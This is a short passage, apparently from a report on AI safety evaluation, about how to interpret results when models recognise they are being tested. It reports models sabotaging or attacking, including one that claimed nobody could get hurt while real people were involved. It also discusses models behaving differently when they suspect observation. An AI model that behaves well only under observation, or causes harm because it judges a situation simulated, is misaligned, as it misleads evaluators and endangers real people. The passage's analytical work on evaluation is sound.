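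When a model recognises a test, the evidence supports treating good and bad results differently rather than discarding them all. A model that behaves well in a test it recognises may not do so in deployment. Good behaviour is more convincing in a simulation like that of Souly and colleagues, who found no confirmed sabotage by four models in coding sessions that the models could not reliably tell from real ones.

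Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a model may claim that nobody can get hurt when the people are real, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A developer might still argue that a model attacked only because it knew nobody could get hurt, and this is possible for GPT-6 Astra, which often suspected a simulation.
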